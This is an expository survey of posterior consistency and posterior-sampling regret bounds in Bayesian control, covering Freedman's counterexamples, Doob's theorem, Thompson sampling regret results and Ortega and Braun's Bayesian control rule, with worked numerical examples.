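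The following example keeps the main idea of Freedman's counterexample, in which the observations are positive whole numbers. The true distribution gives each number k a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. For each m, the rival Pₘ is the true distribution with the number m removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Its total variation distance from the truth is 2⁻ᵐ, so rivals with large m are very close to the truth. Another rival, Q, gives k a probability of 2·3⁻ᵏ, and its divergence from the truth is about 0.118 nats per observation.

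Let Q have prior probability 1/2, and let the prior weight of Pₘ be proportional to exp(−4ᵐ). The first appearance of the number m rules out Pₘ. After 1,000 observations, the smallest number that has not appeared is typically 10 or 11. If it is 10, P₁₀ has prior weight of about exp(−1,000,000), while the evidence ratio for Q is about exp(−118). The posterior probability of Q tends to 1, although Q is wrong and the prior gives positive probability to every total variation neighbourhood of the truth.

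Each Pₘ gives probability zero to a number that does occur, so its divergence is infinite. Q's divergence is finite but not small, so the KL condition fails.

Kleijn recounts an early objection to such examples, that constructing the bad prior requires knowing the truth. Freedman answered it in 1965 with a theorem about all pairs of a true distribution on the whole numbers and a prior. The pairs with a consistent posterior form a meagre (topologically negligible) set. For a typical pair, any given open set of distributions, however far from the truth, receives nearly all the posterior probability again and again.

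Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unreliable in large model spaces. Kleijn draws the narrower conclusion that a condition on the prior was missing, and points out that Schwartz had already supplied one. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* also suggests that the counterexamples may overemphasize cases where Bayesian estimation fails. The prior in a topologically typical pair need not resemble one that anyone would choose.

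Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, made this defence harder with natural-looking examples in which the task is to estimate a location, a single number, from measurements with an unknown error distribution. The location estimate can be inconsistent even when the prior for the errors uses the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions. Barron and colleagues trace the problem to the KL condition, which fails because the prior gives probability to weak neighbourhoods of the truth but none to the set of models at finite divergence. The prior on an infinite-dimensional nuisance parameter can therefore make the estimate of a one-dimensional parameter inconsistent.

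### Consistency at infinite divergence

The KL condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the observations are uniform on [θ, θ + 1] and the prior for θ has a continuous, positive density. Any θ′ other than the true value θ* gives probability zero to part of the interval [θ*, θ* + 1], so KL(θ*‖θ′) is infinite however close θ′ is to θ*. No prior with a density can therefore satisfy Schwartz's first condition, although the posterior is consistent in this example.

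The posterior still converges quickly. A value of θ is compatible with the data only if it lies between the largest observation minus 1 and the smallest observation. This interval always contains θ*, and its expected length is 2/(n + 1), or 0.02 after 99 observations. The evidence ratio is the prior probability of the interval, which shrinks roughly as 1/n, so it stays far above exp(−nε). The proof requires only that this ratio not shrink exponentially, and KL support is one way to ensure that.

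The same repair works in Freedman's setting. If the weight of Pₘ is proportional to 2⁻ᵐ instead of exp(−4ᵐ), the rivals that survive 1,000 observations have a total weight of about 0.001, far more than exp(−118). The posterior then moves to rivals closer and closer to the truth, although each is at infinite divergence.

Kleijn's weaker condition, remote contiguity, covers the uniform example. It requires that events that are extremely improbable under a mixture of models become improbable under the truth. Let B be a set of models with positive prior probability, and let P_B be the distribution of n observations from a single model drawn from the prior restricted to B. For a sequence aₙ that tends to 0, the truth θ* is aₙ-remotely contiguous to P_B if every sequence of statistics with values between 0 and 1 whose expectation under P_B is of smaller order than aₙ also has an expectation that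 tends to 0 under θ*.

Suppose tests separate B from the models outside U, with a total error, averaged over the prior, of smaller order than aₙ. Then, by Kleijn's theorem, the posterior probability of Uᶜ tends to 0 in probability under θ*. In the proof, the existence of these tests implies that the expected posterior probability of Uᶜ under P_B is also of smaller order than aₙ. Because this posterior probability is a statistic between 0 and 1, remote contiguity then implies that it tends to 0 in probability under θ*.

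A KL neighbourhood meets the condition at an exponential rate, by the law-of-large-numbers step in Schwartz's proof. In the uniform example, B can be the interval from θ* to θ* + 1/n. The likelihood of the data under P_B, relative to the truth, is approximately the share of B that lies below the smallest observation. The gap between θ* and the smallest observation is also about 1/n, so this share does not tend to 0, and the condition holds for every aₙ. Because B shrinks with n, Kleijn uses a version of the theorem in which the test errors must shrink faster than the prior probability of B. The definition does not assume independence, so it also covers dependent data.

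Remote contiguity fails for priors supported on Q and finitely many rival distributions like the Pₘ. The event that every removed number has appeared in the sample is impossible under each Pₘ, but its true probability tends to 1.

### Control with noise that the controller cannot influence

Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, carry posterior consistency through to the value of a control problem. At time t the system is in state xₜ, and the controller also sees a context ηₜ, such as the season. It chooses a control uₜ, a random disturbance ξₜ occurs, and the next state is

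xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ, ξₜ).

The function F and the bounded cost of each step are known. The context η is a Markov chain on finitely many values with known transition probabilities. Only the distribution of the disturbance ξ in each context is unknown, and the model gives it a density f(ξ | η, θ). The controller observes every disturbance directly, and its choices affect neither the disturbances nor the contexts.

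In the inventory example, x is the stock, u the order and ξ the demand. Negative stock represents back-orders. When the demand distribution is known, the optimal rule is to order up to a target level that depends on the season, and to order nothing if the stock is already above it.

After N observations, the controller averages the disturbance distribution over the posterior and solves the control problem for this average. It uses the resulting policy for one period, adds the new observation and solves again. Posterior sampling would instead solve the problem for one θ drawn from the posterior. The controller also differs from the Bayes-optimal one, because each solution treats the current posterior as fixed. Milz and colleagues state that they do not study adaptive control in which the posterior is part of the state.

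Their consistency theorem assumes that

- the set of parameters θ is convex and compact, with a non-empty interior;
- the prior density lies between two positive constants;
- the density f is positive everywhere and continuous in θ, and an integrable function bounds its logarithm for all θ;
- the context chain can get from any context to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

The relevant divergence is now an average over contexts,

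K(θ) = Σ ν(η) · KL(q(· | η) ‖ f(· | η, θ)),

where q is the true density and ν(η) is the long-run share of time in context η. If the model contains the truth, K(θ*) = 0. The assumptions make K continuous, so every KL neighbourhood contains a small ball around θ*, and a prior density bounded away from zero gives that ball positive probability. KL support thus follows automatically. The positivity of f excludes cases like the uniform distribution with unknown location.

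No separate tests are needed because, on a compact parameter set, the average log-likelihood converges to its limit uniformly in θ. Relative to the likelihood of θ*, the likelihoods of all models with K(θ) ≥ ε therefore shrink at a uniform exponential rate. The posterior then concentrates on θ*, provided no other parameter gives the same distributions in every context.

Let V_N be the optimal cost computed from the posterior and V* the true optimal cost. Both solve a Bellman equation, and changing the disturbance distribution in that equation changes its right-hand side by at most a constant times the posterior average of ∫|f(ξ | η, θ) − f(ξ | η, θ*)| dξ. With discount factor γ, the total error over all future steps is at most 1/(1 − γ) times this one-step bound. Since the posterior average tends to zero in each of the finitely many contexts, V_N converges to V* with probability 1, uniformly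 over all states and contexts.

Similar reasoning applies to posterior sampling. Suppose the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest total variation distance, over contexts, between the drawn and the true disturbance distributions. For any fixed policy, the expected discounted costs under the two models differ by at most d/(1 − γ)². In the drawn model, the policy optimal for that model does at least as well as the truly optimal policy, so its expected cost in the true system exceeds the optimum by at most 2d/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, this bound is 0.2, compared with a largest possible total cost of 10. As the posterior concentrates, d tends to 0 in probability. The expected one-step losses therefore also tend to 0, and posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean.

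Milz and colleagues also describe the size of the remaining error. For a fixed starting point, √N·(V_N − V*) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

gᵀ I⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient with respect to θ of the expected cost of the truly optimal policy, and I is the Fisher information averaged over contexts, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ. Suppose the disturbance is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the expected total cost rises at a rate of 5 per unit increase in that mean. After 10,000 observations, the standard deviation of the computed cost is about 5/√10,000 = 0.05.

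This result requires more assumptions than consistency. The optimal policy must be unique, and the posterior must become approximately normal around the maximum-likelihood estimate. Milz and colleagues assume this normality because the theorems they build on for Markov chains cover only one-dimensional parameters. They also assume that using the policy computed from the posterior, instead of the true optimal policy, changes the computed cost by less than order 1/√N. They prove this for problems with finitely many states and controls. There, the computed policy eventually becomes optimal, and the remaining error affects only the forecast of its cost.

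All this is comparatively easy because the weights ν(η) do not depend on the policy. Each model has a single divergence from the truth, and evidence against it accumulates at that rate whatever the controller does. Because F is known, one observed disturbance also shows what would have happened under every control. A shop that ordered 20 units and saw a demand of 35 can work out what an order of 40 would have cost, whereas the doctor who gives treatment B learns nothing comparable about A. Here the controller has no reason to explore, and even one that plans with a single best estimate converges if that estimate does.

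The inventory problem loses this property if the shop turns customers away and records only its sales. With 20 units in stock, a demand of 25 and a demand of 50 both appear as 20 sales. The order size then determines what the shop can learn, and a shop that keeps its stock low because it expects little demand may never see evidence that it is wrong.

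## Guarantees on average over a known prior

Schwartz's theorem assumes independent observations, so it does not cover data that depend on the controller's own actions, such as the sales records of a shop that turns customers away. The known-prior assumption, that θ* was drawn from the controller's prior w, gives results that hold for every policy and every prior, but only on average over w or for all models except a set with prior probability zero.

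### Doob's theorem

Let wₜ(M) be the posterior probability, given the history hₜ, that θ* belongs to a set M of models. Under the known-prior assumption, this is the true conditional probability of that event, so averaging over everything that could happen next gives back the current value:

E[wₜ₊₁(M) | hₜ] = wₜ(M).

A sequence with this property is a martingale. In the doctor's problem, one use of treatment A moves the probability of θ₁ from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance, and one use of B leaves it at 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so no rule for choosing treatments can change it. The property depends on averaging over the prior. If θ₁ is the true model, A succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the mean probability of θ₁ after one use of A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

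A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. The expected sum of its squared changes is at most w₀(M)(1 − w₀(M)), which is never more than 1/4. So, on average, the posterior probability of a set changes by more than 0.1 on at most 25 steps, however long the controller runs and whatever policy it follows.

The limit is the probability that θ* belongs to M given the infinite history. It is 0 or 1 only if that history determines whether θ* belongs to M. For example, if a doctor always gives B, the probability of θ₁ converges to 0.5.

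Doob's theorem (1949) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the true model θ*. Doob only outlined a proof, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full one. Suppose that θ* is drawn from the prior, the observations are independent draws from p(y | θ*), and no two models give the same distribution. Then, with probability 1, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ* tends to 1 as the number of observations grows, and the posterior mean of any function g(θ) with a finite prior expectation tends to g(θ*). *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) points out that, if g² also has a finite prior expectation, applying this result to both g and g² shows that the posterior variance of g tends to zero.

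The proof has two steps:

1. The posterior mean of g is a martingale, so it converges to the mean of g given all the data.
2. By the law of large numbers, infinitely many observations reveal the probability of every event in a countable collection that is rich enough to determine the whole distribution. Different models have different distributions, so the data reveal θ*, and the mean of g given all the data is g(θ*).

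Most of Miller's work goes into showing that the map from infinite data sequences to θ* is measurable, which is a technical part of step 2.

Step 1 works for any controller, but Step 2 relies on independent observations from a single distribution. A controller's actions can prevent the data from distinguishing between the models. Extending Doob's theorem to control therefore requires showing that the controller's actions produce data that identify the model.

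### The matching identity

Regret bounds can avoid this difficulty, because a controller can act well without identifying the model. They rest on a simple fact about posterior sampling. Given the history, the true model θ* has the posterior as its distribution, and so does the model θₖ that the controller draws for episode k. For any bounded function g that the history determines,

E[g(θ*) | h] = E[g(θₖ) | h].

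The two models need not be equal. Given the history, they are independent draws from the same distribution.

Let V(θ, π) be the expected reward of policy π over one episode in model θ, let π* be optimal for θ*, and let πₖ be optimal for θₖ. The regret of episode k is

V(θ*, π*) − V(θ*, πₖ) = [V(θ*, π*) − V(θₖ, πₖ)] + [V(θₖ, πₖ) − V(θ*, πₖ)].

The first bracket is the difference between the optimal values of the true model and the drawn model, and its mean is zero by the identity. The remaining term is the difference between the value the drawn model predicts for πₖ and the actual value of πₖ, so it does not involve the unknown policy π*.

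The doctor's problem, with both models at probability 0.5, shows how this works:

| True model | Drawn model | Treatment | Regret | Predicted minus actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | θ₁ | A | 0 | 0 |
| θ₁ | θ₂ | B | 0.4 | 0 |
| θ₂ | θ₁ | A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | θ₂ | B | 0 | 0 |

Each row has probability 1/4. The last two columns differ row by row, but both average 0.15.

If posterior sampling has high expected regret, its predictions about the policies it follows must therefore be wrong on average, and following those policies produces the data that correct them. The greedy rule can keep incurring regret even when its predictions are correct. The greedy doctor who switches to B after one failure of A predicts B's success rate correctly and so has no error to correct. But θ₁ still has probability 0.2, so the expected regret for every later patient is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The sampling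 doctor has a higher expected regret for the next patient, 0.096, but continues to learn.

### Bounds for tasks that restart

Osband and colleagues used the identity to bound regret in Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The prediction error for a policy is the sum of one-step errors along the path that the controller actually takes. After N visits to a state-action pair, the estimated transition probabilities are off by about √(S/N) in total, and this error changes the predicted value by at most about H√(S/N).

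This applies to the true model with high probability, by standard concentration inequalities. It also applies to the drawn model with the same probability, because the history determines the set of plausible models and the identity covers membership in that set. Summing 1/√N over all visits gives at most about 2√(SAT) after T steps, so the Bayesian regret is

Õ(HS√(AT)),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every prior on such processes.

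The regret bound is very loose for small problems. Osband and colleagues tested posterior sampling on RiverSwim, in which a swimmer moves along six states and must swim upstream to reach the large reward. With episodes of 20 steps, total regret after 10,000 steps was 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the most favourable model that is still plausible. With the constants in the proof, the bound for a problem of this size stays above one unit per step for more than ten million steps. RiverSwim is also a single fixed system rather than a draw from the prior, so the low regret there does not depend on the known-prior assumption.

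Information theory gives another way to bound regret. An episode's information ratio is the square of its expected regret divided by the information it provides about the model. If this ratio is at most Γ in every episode, the expected regret over K episodes is at most √(KΓI), where I is the total information gained. Since I cannot exceed the entropy of a suitably discretised model, a bound on Γ is enough to bound the regret.

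*Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) uses Doob's theorem for this. As the posterior concentrates on the truth, the expected ratio approaches λ²H, where λ is the spread of the optimal value across states plus the range of the rewards. For finite state and action sets, the Bayesian regret is then Õ(λ√(HSAT)) for large enough T. If some policy can get from any state to any other within D steps, λ is at most D + 1, which can be much smaller than H.

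The result needs strong assumptions. The parts of the model for different steps of the episode must be independent under the prior, and the controller's data must identify the true model. Almost every optimal policy must also visit almost every state and action. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so a finite problem with two or more actions violates this condition unless the controller chooses among policies that always randomise a little. The bound also contains a constant for the episodes before the posterior has concentrated, and Moradipari and colleagues warn that this constant can dominate in practice.

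Goo and Hong removed the assumptions in 2026 and proved that the Bayesian regret is

Õ(H√(SAT) + S²AH²)

for every prior, even when the transition probabilities depend on the step within the episode. The leading term is smaller than that of Osband and colleagues by a factor of √S.

The obstacle was that the drawn transition probabilities Pₖ and the values Vₖ of later states come from the same draw. If a value function is fixed in advance, averaging it over N observed transitions gives an error of about H/√N. To cover all value functions at once, one has to multiply this by √S. Goo and Hong insert the observed transition frequencies P̂ and split the one-step error (Pₖ − P*)Vₖ into

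(Pₖ − P̂)Vₖ + (P̂ − P*)V* + (P̂ − P*)(Vₖ − V*).

In the first two terms, each model appears with its own value function, which is fixed once the model is fixed. The small error therefore applies to the true model directly and to the drawn model through the matching identity. Only the last term requires the larger bound, and Vₖ − V* shrinks as the controller learns, so the extra factor appears only in the S²AH² part.

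If we ignore constants and logarithms, that part exceeds the leading term for about S³AH episodes, which is 8,640 episodes with 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps per episode.

For some priors, no controller, including the Bayes-optimal one, can improve on the theorem's leading term by more than a constant or logarithmic factor, because the random family of hard problems used to prove the worst-case lower bound can serve as the prior. Under easier priors, posterior sampling may still do much worse than the Bayes-optimal controller. When transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode, the best possible rate is lower, and the theorem's bound exceeds it by a factor of √H.

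### When the controller may redraw

In a task that never restarts, a controller that redraws every N steps can lose a fixed amount of reward each time, because it abandons one plan and starts another. The total loss then grows in proportion to T. To achieve sublinear regret, the controller has to keep its draws for longer and longer.

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari claimed a Bayesian regret of Õ(√T) for their rule of redrawing when a measure of accumulated information has doubled. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reports an error in their proof.

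Let J(θ) be the best average reward attainable in model θ. At the moment of the draw, J(θ*) and J(θₖ) have the same mean given the history. The proof treated them as having the same mean at every later step until the next redraw. But if the controller keeps a draw for L steps, L can depend on both θ* and θₖ, and then in general

E[L · J(θ*) | h] ≠ E[L · J(θₖ) | h].

Osband and Van Roy give an example with one state and one action. The reward is either always 0 or always 1, with equal prior probability. The controller redraws as soon as it has received a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps at the latest. Two cases matter over the first 1,000 steps, each with probability 1/4:

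- The true reward is 1 and the drawn one is 0. The controller discovers the mistake after one step, so the difference J(θ*) − J(θₖ) adds up to 1.
- The true reward is 0 and the drawn one is 1. The controller keeps the wrong draw for 1,000 steps, and the difference adds up to −1,000.

The expected sum is (1 − 1,000)/4 = −249.75, but the proof requires it to be zero. If a reward of 0 triggered the redraw instead, the expected sum would be +249.75, and the faulty step could make the regret look smaller than it is. The example refutes the proof but not the theorem, which Osband and Van Roy suggest treating as a conjecture.

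*Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017) repaired the argument with a different schedule. Its controller redraws when the number of visits to some state-action pair has more than doubled since the last draw, or when the current draw has lasted one step longer than the previous one. The length Lₖ therefore never exceeds Lₖ₋₁ + 1, which is already fixed when the controller draws θₖ.

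They work with costs between 0 and 1. If C(θ) is the lowest average cost attainable in model θ, the matching identity gives

E[Lₖ C(θₖ)] ≤ E[(Lₖ₋₁ + 1) C(θₖ)] = E[(Lₖ₋₁ + 1) C(θ*)].

The right-hand side, summed over all draws, exceeds the optimal cost by at most one unit per draw. T steps contain at most √(2SAT ln T) draws, which is about 18,000 for a million steps with 6 states and 2 actions. The excess therefore grows no faster than roughly √T.

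The complete regret bound is Õ(ΨS√(AT)), where Ψ limits how much total cost a bad starting state can add compared with a good one under optimal control. The bound requires every model in the prior's support to be weakly communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Without such a condition, an irreversible choice like the one in Adelman and colleagues' problem can make the regret linear. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the schedule to systems with countably infinitely many states.

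A simpler repair is to fix all the redraw times in advance, as Theocharous, Wen, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do in *Scalar Posterior Sampling with Applications*. The length of each stretch is then a constant, so the matching identity applies directly. They prove a Bayesian regret bound that also covers continuous states and actions.

| Source | Task | Conditions | Bayesian regret after T steps |
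|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Episodes of H steps | None on the prior | Õ(HS√(AT)) |
| Moradipari and colleagues | Episodes of H steps | Independence between steps, identifying data, optimal policies that visit almost everything | Õ(λ√(HSAT)) for large T |
| Goo and Hong | Episodes of H steps | None on the prior | Õ(H√(SAT) + S²AH²) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | No restarts | Weakly communicating models, bounded Ψ | Õ(ΨS√(AT)) |

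### From small regret to the right action

A controller with sublinear regret can still take a bad action at fixed times forever, as in the bandit example with bad pulls at powers of two. In *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling*, Kalkanlı and Özgür (2020) proved that posterior sampling cannot behave this way under a known prior. For a bandit with finitely or countably many actions and a fresh draw at every step, they showed that if the Bayesian regret is sublinear, the probability of taking the optimal action tends to 1 almost surely.

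The proof combines the martingale property with the regret. Let αₜ(a) be the posterior probability that action a is optimal, with ties broken in a fixed order. Posterior sampling takes action a with probability αₜ(a).

1. Since αₜ(a) is a martingale between 0 and 1, it converges to a limit α(a).
2. Let δ(θ*, a) be the expected reward lost by taking a instead of the optimal action. Given the history, the controller's choice is independent of θ*, so the expected regret at time t is at least E[δ(θ*, a) αₜ(a)].
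3. Because the regret is sublinear, the time average of this quantity tends to zero. The quantity itself also converges, by step 1 and dominated convergence, so E[δ(θ*, a) α(a)] = 0.
4. The product δ(θ*, a) α(a) is never negative, so it must be zero with probability 1. The limit α(a) is therefore zero for every action that is suboptimal under θ*.
5. The limits sum to 1, because they are the probabilities given the entire infinite history. If the optimal action is unique, its limit is 1. Kalkanlı and Özgür handle ties by induction over the ordered actions.

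Step 1 rules out the bandit's fixed schedule, because there the probability of the bad action keeps jumping between 0 and 1.

The share of the first T steps in which the controller takes action a also tends to 1 if a is optimal and to 0 otherwise. The share is therefore a strongly consistent estimator of the optimal action, and an observer who sees only the actions can work out in the long run which one is best. The controller may still take suboptimal actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently, like the bandit controller that pulls the bad arm with probability 1/t.

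The argument also works for finite Markov decision processes with restarts if we treat each deterministic policy as one action and each episode as one step. There are finitely many such policies, and the bound of Osband and colleagues ensures sublinear regret for every prior. The chance that the next draw leads to a suboptimal policy therefore tends to zero with probability 1. This holds even if the posterior never separates all the models, as with the doctor who keeps giving the right treatment without learning the other treatment's exact success rate.

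### From the average to a particular model

Bayesian regret is a weighted average of the regret R(θ) under each model, with the prior as weights. In tasks with restarts, no R(θ) is negative, so a model with prior probability w(θ) satisfies

R(θ) ≤ Bayesian regret / w(θ).

If a model has prior probability 0.01, its regret is at most 100 times the Bayesian regret. The factor does not depend on T, so a bound that grows as √T still does. But it can take much longer to become useful. If the Bayesian regret is at most c√T, the average loss per step falls below ε after (c/ε)² steps. For the model with probability 0.01, the guarantee takes 10,000 times as long. (With the average-cost criterion of Ouyang and colleagues, R(θ) can be as low as −Ψ, and one has to add Ψ to the Bayesian regret before dividing.)

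A result that holds with probability 1 on average over the prior also holds with probability 1 under every model with positive prior probability, without any added factor. With finitely or countably many models, the theorem of Kalkanlı and Özgür therefore applies to each one with positive prior probability.

Under a continuous prior, this bound gives no information about any single model, but one can still bound the regret for most models. At any fixed T, the models whose regret exceeds 100 times the Bayesian regret have a total prior probability of at most 0.01, although these models may change with T. Osband and colleagues show that if θ* is drawn from the prior restricted to a family with positive probability, the regret divided by T^α tends to zero in probability for any α > 1/2. This guarantee is still an average over the family, and a particular member can have high regret.

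The most obvious exceptions occur when the true success rate lies outside the range of the prior. Suppose treatment B is known to succeed 80 percent of the time, and the prior for A's success rate is uniform between 30 and 70 percent. The controller always gives B, and its Bayesian regret is zero. If A actually succeeds 90 percent of the time, the controller loses 0.1 successes per patient on average, forever.

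An exception can also lie within the range. In Schwartz's example with a uniform prior on [1, 2), the posterior is inconsistent only at θ = 1, which has prior probability zero.

Critics of Doob's theorem point out that one can make the exceptional set as large as one likes. Miller cites an argument by Barron and colleagues that if a prior puts all its probability on one point, the theorem holds but the posterior is inconsistent everywhere else. Miller replies that this is a fault of the prior. If the models have finitely many real parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has volume zero. This is a good defence for a control problem with a few unknown coefficients, though Miller concedes that the theorem does not identify whether a given point is an exception. In infinite-dimensional models the exceptional set can be very large, and conditions such as KL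 support are needed to establish consistency at a particular θ*.

### Least squares as a Bayesian estimate

Control theorists have used Doob's argument even for controllers that have no prior. Consider the system

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + noise,

where x is the state, u is the control, and the noise is standard normal. The coefficients a and b are unknown. Least squares estimates them by minimising the sum of squared prediction errors.

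If we give a and b independent standard normal priors, their posterior mean is the least-squares estimate with a small penalty for large coefficients. The posterior mean is a martingale with bounded variance, so it converges with probability 1, whatever rule we use to choose the controls. Because the normal density is positive everywhere, the estimate also converges with probability 1 for every fixed pair (a, b) outside a set of area zero. The prior is only a device in the proof, so the coefficients need not have come from a random process. Sternby began this line of work in 1977, Rootzén and Sternby developed it in 1984, and Kumar applied it to adaptive control in 1990.

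The estimates converge to the true coefficients only if the posterior variance tends to zero in every direction. Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 1, and the controller always uses u = −0.5x. The next state is then (a − 0.5b)·x plus noise, so the controller can learn only that a − 0.5b = 0.5. The variance of 0.5a + b stays at its prior value of 1.25, and the estimates converge to a = 0.4 and b = −0.2.

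These values predict the system perfectly under the current rule, but b has the wrong sign. A controller that used them to try to bring the state to zero in one step would choose u = 2x, which would triple the real state. That step would also provide the missing information, because u would no longer be −0.5 times x.

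## The Bayesian control rule and its convergence proof

Ortega and Braun assumed a single true model θ* from a finite set, rather than averaging over the prior, and asked whether a controller that redraws its model from the posterior at every step ends up acting like one that knew θ* from the start. They derived their Bayesian control rule from a criterion that contains no rewards.

### Staying close to an informed controller

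Suppose the designer already has a tailored controller for each model θ. It predicts the system correctly if θ is true, and it follows a policy π_θ that suits θ. The designer doesn't know which model is true, and wants a single controller π that stays as close as possible to the tailored controller for the true model. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, measure closeness by KL divergence (relative entropy). At each step they take the divergence from π_θ's action probabilities to π's and add the corresponding divergence for the predicted observations. They then sum over time and average over the prior.

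To find the best action probabilities after a history h, we need only the terms that contain π(a | h):

−Σ w(θ) · P(h | θ) · Σ π_θ(a | h) · ln π(a | h).

The first sum runs over models and the second over actions. P(h | θ) is the probability of the observations in h under θ, given the actions in h. By Bayes' rule, w(θ) · P(h | θ) = P(h) · w(θ | h), so the expression equals

−P(h) · Σ q(a) · ln π(a | h), where q(a) = Σ w(θ | h) · π_θ(a | h).

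By Gibbs' inequality, a sum of this form is smallest when π(a | h) = q(a). The controller can act with these probabilities by drawing θ from the posterior and then drawing an action from π_θ. This is posterior sampling with a new draw of θ at every step.

The rule randomizes because the divergence is logarithmic. If the doctor assigns θ₁ a probability of 0.8, the expected divergence for the next action is −0.8 · ln π(A) − 0.2 · ln π(B), which reaches its minimum of 0.50 nats at π(A) = 0.8. Always giving A would make the divergence infinite, because there is a 0.2 probability that the tailored controller gives B. Rewards affect the rule only through the tailored policies, so the rule would be the same if the wrong treatment did a thousand times more harm. Ortega and Braun point out that their problem differs from Bayes-optimal control.

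The total divergence can be infinite for every controller. For example, if the past actions are all B, the posterior stays at 0.5 and even the best rule adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats at every step. The criterion therefore determines a single rule only if we minimise each term separately, as the proof does.

### Why a controller's own actions are not evidence

The derivation left the probabilities of past actions out of P(h | θ). Someone watching an expert who knows the true model would be right to include them, because the expert gives A only if A is better, which makes the choice of A evidence for θ₁. The controller chooses without knowing the true model, so its own choices are not evidence about which model is true.

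Suppose the doctor counts their own treatment choices as evidence anyway, starting from equal probabilities for θ₁ and θ₂. The doctor draws θ₁ and gives A. Only θ₁'s tailored policy gives A, so the probability of θ₁ rises to 1 before the patient responds. If θ₂ is true, this mistake happens half the time, and the doctor then gives A forever, with a success rate of 20 percent instead of 40.

The error persists when the expert is imperfect. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, simulated a bandit with five arms, where the best arm pays off 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If the controller counts its own pull of arm 3 as evidence, the odds of arm 3 against arm 1 rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure then divides them by 3, so a failed pull still doubles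 the odds in favor of arm 3.

This controller settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show for it. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards. In the three runs where the controller ignored the evidence from past actions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

The 2009 simulation shows how a controller's own actions can sustain a wrong belief. Each of the two models has a preferred action, which the controller tailored to that model takes 90 percent of the time. The observation probabilities differ much less between the models, at 0.6 and 0.4. When a controller is nearly sure of the wrong model, its actions add about 1.76 nats per step to that belief, while the observations remove only 0.08. Some runs therefore settled permanently on the wrong controller. Under the Bayesian control rule, every run approached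 the right one.

In causal theory, the controller's past actions are interventions. An intervention fixes a variable from outside, which cuts its link to the causes that would normally determine it. The likelihood of a past action then equals 1 under every model and drops out of Bayes' rule. Ortega and Braun (2013) explain the intuition in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, writing that an agent can be surprised by its observations but not by actions it chose itself.

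Most work on adaptive control arrives at the right posterior without mentioning interventions. Ortega and Braun (2010) explain in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* that ordinary decision theory treats the policy as a choice rather than a random variable, so conditioning and intervening give the same result. The distinction matters when a single probability model covers both the system and an expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a language model that continues a conversation and treats its own earlier sentences as if a person had written them.

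### Divergence processes and the core

The convergence proof is in Ortega and Braun (2010), *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*. It follows the evidence against each rival model θ through the divergence process

dₜ(θ) = Σ ln [P(o | θ*) / P(o | θ)],

where the sum runs over the first t observations o, and each probability is conditional on the history and the action at that step. Since the posterior probability of θ is at most (w(θ)/w(θ*)) · exp(−dₜ(θ)), it vanishes if dₜ(θ) grows without limit.

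The process dₜ(θ) grows at a rate that depends on the policy, which the controller keeps changing. Ortega and Braun therefore group the steps by the model the controller drew. The part of dₜ(θ) from each group is a sub-divergence, g, with mean G. G is never negative, by Gibbs' inequality, so no policy produces evidence against the true model on average.

The core of θ* is the set of models that behave like θ* under θ*'s own policy. More precisely, a model is outside the core if G grows without limit whenever the controller follows θ*'s policy with at least some fixed probability ξ at each step. For the doctor's problem with its third model θ₃, the cores are as follows:

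| True model | Its best treatment | Core |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ (A 0.8, B 0.4) | A | θ₁, θ₃ |
| θ₂ (A 0.2, B 0.4) | B | θ₁, θ₂ |
| θ₃ (A 0.8, B 0.1) | A | θ₁, θ₃ |

The theorems use two conditions, boundedness and consistency. Boundedness requires that for every δ > 0 there is a constant C such that |g − G| ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy, every t and every set of steps up to t. Consistency requires that if θ is in the core of θ*, the policy of θ converges to that of θ*.

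**Theorem 1.** Let M be the number of models. Under boundedness, for every δ > 0 there is a λ > 0 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of θ* is at least λ/M at every t. To prove this, note that each sub-divergence is at least −C, by boundedness and because its mean is not negative. There are at most M sub-divergences, so dₜ(θ) ≥ −MC. With equal prior probabilities, no other model can be more than exp(MC) times as probable as θ*. Some model always has a probability of at least 1/M, so θ* has a probability of at least exp(−MC)/M.

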